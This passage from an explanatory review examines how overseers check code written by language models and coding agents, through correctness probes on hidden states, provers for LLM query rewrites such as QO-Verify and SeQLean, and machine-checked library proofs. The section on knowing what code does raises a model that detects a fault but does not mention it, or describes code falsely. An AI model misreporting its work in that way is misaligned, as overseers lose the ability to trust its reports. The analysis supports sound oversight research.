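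| Source of the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own programs | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Programs from another benchmark, MBPP+ | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Tasks and programs written by a language model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Single-fault pairs | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Single-fault pairs plus rewritten faulty programs | 19.0 | 48.5 |

On new single-fault pairs from BigCodeBench, the fourth direction picked the correct program 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On BigCodeBench's own candidates, it scored 19.6 percent, which is worse than guessing. Part of the failure came from choosing the wrong layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose the layer, the score rose to 32.9 percent, still far below 56.7 percent.

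They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different ability from judging independent attempts. The edits used to damage programs may also leave recognizable traces. The most common edit on BigCodeBench deletes a statement, and others replace a condition with True or a returned value with None. A direction that detected that something was missing would do well on pairs of original and damaged programs without representing whether a program does what was requested.

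The rewritten programs bear most directly on the fourth premise. Adding them barely changed the accuracies, so Ribeiro and colleagues infer that the direction doesn't seem to depend on features such as variable names. But the other model rewrote only faulty programs, and an overseer needs to know whether rewriting changes the score of either a correct program or a faulty one. The accuracies don't show this, but a count of flipped verdicts would.

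### Probes on agents at work

An agent's code changes while it works, and much of the project lies outside the text it has read. To study agents under these conditions, Silva and colleagues ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks, which gave 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. After each edit, they checked whether the program was well formed, whether it passed all the task's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any previously passing test now failed. Linear probes then predicted these results from the model's hidden states for the text it was writing.

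Probes predicting whether the program passed all tests reached an AUC of 0.83 with the Qwen model and 0.73 with Laguna. Probes trained on one benchmark partly transferred to the other, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.78 for the two measures of correctness. Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program some steps later, a look-ahead they call the agent's "latent programming horizon". For Laguna, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to about 0.55 for the program 25 steps later on one benchmark, and from about 0.82 to about 0.65 on the other.

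Much of this result could come from the probe detecting something simpler, such as whether the agent has edited the program yet. The program always fails the task's tests before the first edit, since the task is to make them pass. Suppose that half the recorded hidden states come from before the first edit, and that the program passes in 60 percent of the rest. A probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit would then have an AUC of 0.86. The agent also reads the output of tests it runs, so its hidden states may encode a result it has already read. Silva and colleagues' control probes scored 0.50, but they were trained on shuffled labels, so they would have scored that even if the main probe detected only edits or test output.

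The look-ahead has a similar weakness. The median run contained only two edits, so the program 25 steps later may well be the same as the current one. A stricter test would compare runs on the same task, each after its first edit and before any test output, to see whether the probe separates working edits from failing ones.

The fourth premise could be tested with existing materials, since Silva et al. and Mahmud et al. used the same two benchmarks and had one scaffold in common. Running the probes on the rewritten projects, while keeping the agent's edits fixed, would show how often the predicted verdict flips. Silva et al. point out that their probes show only what a linear classifier can decode, not what the agent uses.

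### Checking the code instead

A reviewer can also examine the code instead of the model. This is easier for query rewriting, because the reviewer can compare the new query with the original. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study for its figure of over 3,100 rewrites, a third of them wrong, but Narasayya and Chaudhuri of Microsoft, who wrote that study, give a different account of the numbers.

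Narasayya and Chaudhuri asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, to speed up about 120 queries from four Microsoft customers and more than 220 from public benchmarks. They ran each rewrite and its original on the same database and discarded the rewrites that returned different results, about 32 percent. The 3,100 are the rewrites that were left. If 32 percent is the share of all rewrites they ran, there were about 4,600, of which about 1,500 changed the results. Only a third of the 3,100 were rewrites of customers' queries.

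So the error rate is about the same as in *Few Rows Tell Them Apart*, but it covers a larger set of rewrites, most of them probably of benchmark queries. The true rate is at least this high, because Narasayya and Chaudhuri ran each pair on only one database. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

To find out which of the 3,100 were truly equivalent, Narasayya and Chaudhuri used Microsoft SQL Server's own query optimizer, whose rules preserve a query's meaning. Take three tables X, Y and Z, and write ⋈ for a join. One query computes (X ⋈ Y) ⋈ Z and another computes (Z ⋈ Y) ⋈ X. Their method, QO-Verify, works as follows:

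1. It has the optimizer collect every version of the first query that its rules can produce. Regrouping gives X ⋈ (Y ⋈ Z), among others.
2. It does the same for the second query. Swapping the sides of both joins also gives X ⋈ (Y ⋈ Z).
3. It looks for a version that both collections contain. If there is one, the queries are equivalent. If not, the answer is "unknown".

QO-Verify proved 37 percent of the 3,100 rewrites equivalent, in a median time of 1.2 seconds. The prover QED could not prove any of the rewrites of customers' queries equivalent. QO-Verify never shows that a rewrite is not equivalent, and it depends on the optimizer's rules being correct.

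However, the 37 percent includes many easy cases. One of the four prompts asked the model only for *hints*, which affect how the optimizer runs a query without changing its meaning. QO-Verify proved 95 percent of these. For the three prompts that asked for changes to the query itself, it proved 24, 20 and 8 percent, with 8 percent for the prompt that let the model change anything.

Out of every 100 rewrites, about 32 visibly changed the results, 25 were provably equivalent, and 43 gave the same results on one database but had no proof. Refusing those 43 is safe but gives up most of the speedup. For the median query, the best rewrite that returned the same results cut running time by 38 percent, while the best proved rewrite cut it by only 3 percent.

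*Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension built by Microsoft that works this way. It uses a language model to propose rewrites of a query and skips any that QO-Verify can't prove equivalent. In the paper's example, the original query takes 20 seconds. The model proposes five rewrites, the extension runs two of them, and one is over 98 percent faster than the original. The whole search takes 78 seconds. The model also writes a comment explaining why its rewrite should be faster, but the extension's decision doesn't depend on the comment or on anything inside the model.

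### Two translations of one request

When a request is in English, there is no original query to compare the generated SQL with. Gadgil and colleagues designed SeQLean for this case. A language model translates the request into two SQL queries, ideally one written for speed and one for readability, and SeQLean tries to prove in Lean that they are equivalent. Suppose the request is for customers who ordered a pen at a price of 10. If the model writes A and B, a proof of equivalence exists. If it writes A and C, Ben's order is a counterexample, so at least one translation must be wrong.

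A proof shows that the translations agree with each other. For them to be wrong as well, both must contain the same mistake, which Gadgil and colleagues consider unlikely. How unlikely depends on where mistakes come from. Suppose that each translation is wrong 20 percent of the time, that the mistakes are independent, and that two wrong translations are equivalent one time in ten. Then only 0.6 percent of equivalent pairs are wrong:

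(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.006

Suppose instead that half of each translation's mistakes come from ambiguous requests that cause the same error in both translations. For example, "customers who ordered pens and ink" may mean those who ordered both or those who ordered either. The share of equivalent pairs that are wrong then rises to about 12 percent. Shared mistakes are a serious possibility because one model wrote both queries from the same sentence. Gadgil and colleagues' main evaluation counted proofs on existing pairs of queries, and SeQLean settled 112 of 397 pairs from Calcite and 42 of 64 from research papers. The evaluation did not measure how often agreeing translations were correct.

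Lean's library of mathematics lets SeQLean prove some equivalences that other provers can't. One of its examples carries over to Orders:

```sql
SELECT cust FROM Orders GROUP BY cust
HAVING AVG(price * price) >= AVG(price) * AVG(price)
```

The HAVING line keeps a customer only if the average of their squared prices is at least the square of their average price. For Ana's orders at 10 and 25, these values are 362.5 and 306.25. The difference, 56.25, is the variance of the prices (their average squared distance from the mean), which is never negative. So if every order has a price, the HAVING line never removes a customer, and the query is equivalent to one without it.

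This proof is correct, but it covers only exact numbers, because SeQLean treats decimal columns as fractions. Real databases often store them as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which involve rounding, so the theorem may not hold for the database in use. For example, if a customer has three orders at 0.1 and the system adds the prices one after another, their average comes out slightly above 0.1. The square of that average then exceeds the average of the squares, and the query drops the customer.

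SeQLean also treats every result as a set of rows, so it would count J and K as equivalent even without DISTINCT. Its refutations can be wrong as well. On the Calcite pairs it produced 15 counterexamples, none for the four pairs known to be inequivalent. Gadgil and colleagues attributed all 15 to their model of SQL and discarded them. They could do this because they already knew which pairs were equivalent, but an overseer checking a new pair would not know that.

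### Proofs about whole libraries

A reviewer can ask for a proof that a program has a stated property, instead of comparing it with another program. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to be slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

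The model's reliability matters much less here because a checker goes through every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude or read its argument. People still have to read the property being proved. For example, the proofs for a library for RISC-V processors show that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and they don't show that the library computes the right answer.

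### Where direct checking stops

Because equivalence is undecidable in general and any prover's rules have gaps, an overseer will be left with unknown cases, like the 43 in every 100 rewrites. These may include both equivalent pairs and inequivalent pairs that gave the same results on the single database used to test them.

Most of an agent's work also has no reference program to compare against. When the task is to fix a bug or add a feature, the new program should behave differently from the old one, so proving them equivalent would mean the agent had failed. Equivalence checks can still catch unintended changes in the parts that should behave the same, if someone can identify those parts.

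A written specification replaces the reference, but it can be wrong or too weak. Suppose an overseer asks for a proof that every customer a query returns has ordered a pen. A query that returns nobody satisfies this. SeQLean's weaker checks have the same gap. In one of Gadgil and colleagues' examples, a query for eligible voters must return only people who also appear in the result of a query for people aged 18 or over. An empty result passes this check too. A proof may also rest on an assumption about the data, such as that a stored total always equals quantity times price. SeQLean lists such assumptions in the theorem, but someone still has to check that they are true of the database.

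In each case, people have to get a short statement right instead of reviewing a large amount of code. That is usually an improvement, but no prover can check that the statement matches what its author meant.

### Knowing what code does and saying so

A model may represent what its code does and still describe it falsely, which is a valid objection to the argument from oversight. Even if a probe detects a fault in the code from the model's hidden states, the model may not mention it. A model can also describe code falsely without any intent to mislead. Opus-5.5, for example, gave the right verdict on the Mandelbrot programs but supported it with a false claim about their variables.

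Evidence that models represent meaning would therefore be a reason to read their hidden states directly rather than trust their summaries. This still requires outside evidence, because someone has to label the programs used to train the probe. Di Cicco, Ribeiro and colleagues, and Silva and colleagues all took their correctness labels from tests. If the tests miss a certain kind of fault, faulty programs get labeled "correct", and the probe learns to classify them as correct.

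### Whether overseers need the model's view

The other objection is that an overseer cares about what the code does, not how the model represents it. This is right when a proof is available. A probe would not make Lee and colleagues' tool any safer, because a proved rewrite is equivalent to the original whatever the model represented while writing it. Likewise, a failed test is enough to show that a program is faulty.

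The objection is weaker for code that passes its tests but has no proof, which describes most of what agents write today. Even an imperfect score could help an overseer decide which of this code to read first. A probe would be worth using only if it did better than easier methods, such as running more tests or having a separate model read the code. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which a correctness direction outperformed the model's own stated confidence, but that is an easier standard to meet, and none of the three probing studies compared a probe with a separate reviewer.

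Direct checking can also help evaluate the probes. Before relying on a reviewer for unproved code, an overseer could test it on pairs of queries proved equivalent and on similar-looking pairs shown not to be. The overseer would count how often the reviewer's verdict changes when only the wording changes, and how often it stays the same when a one-word change makes a correct query wrong.
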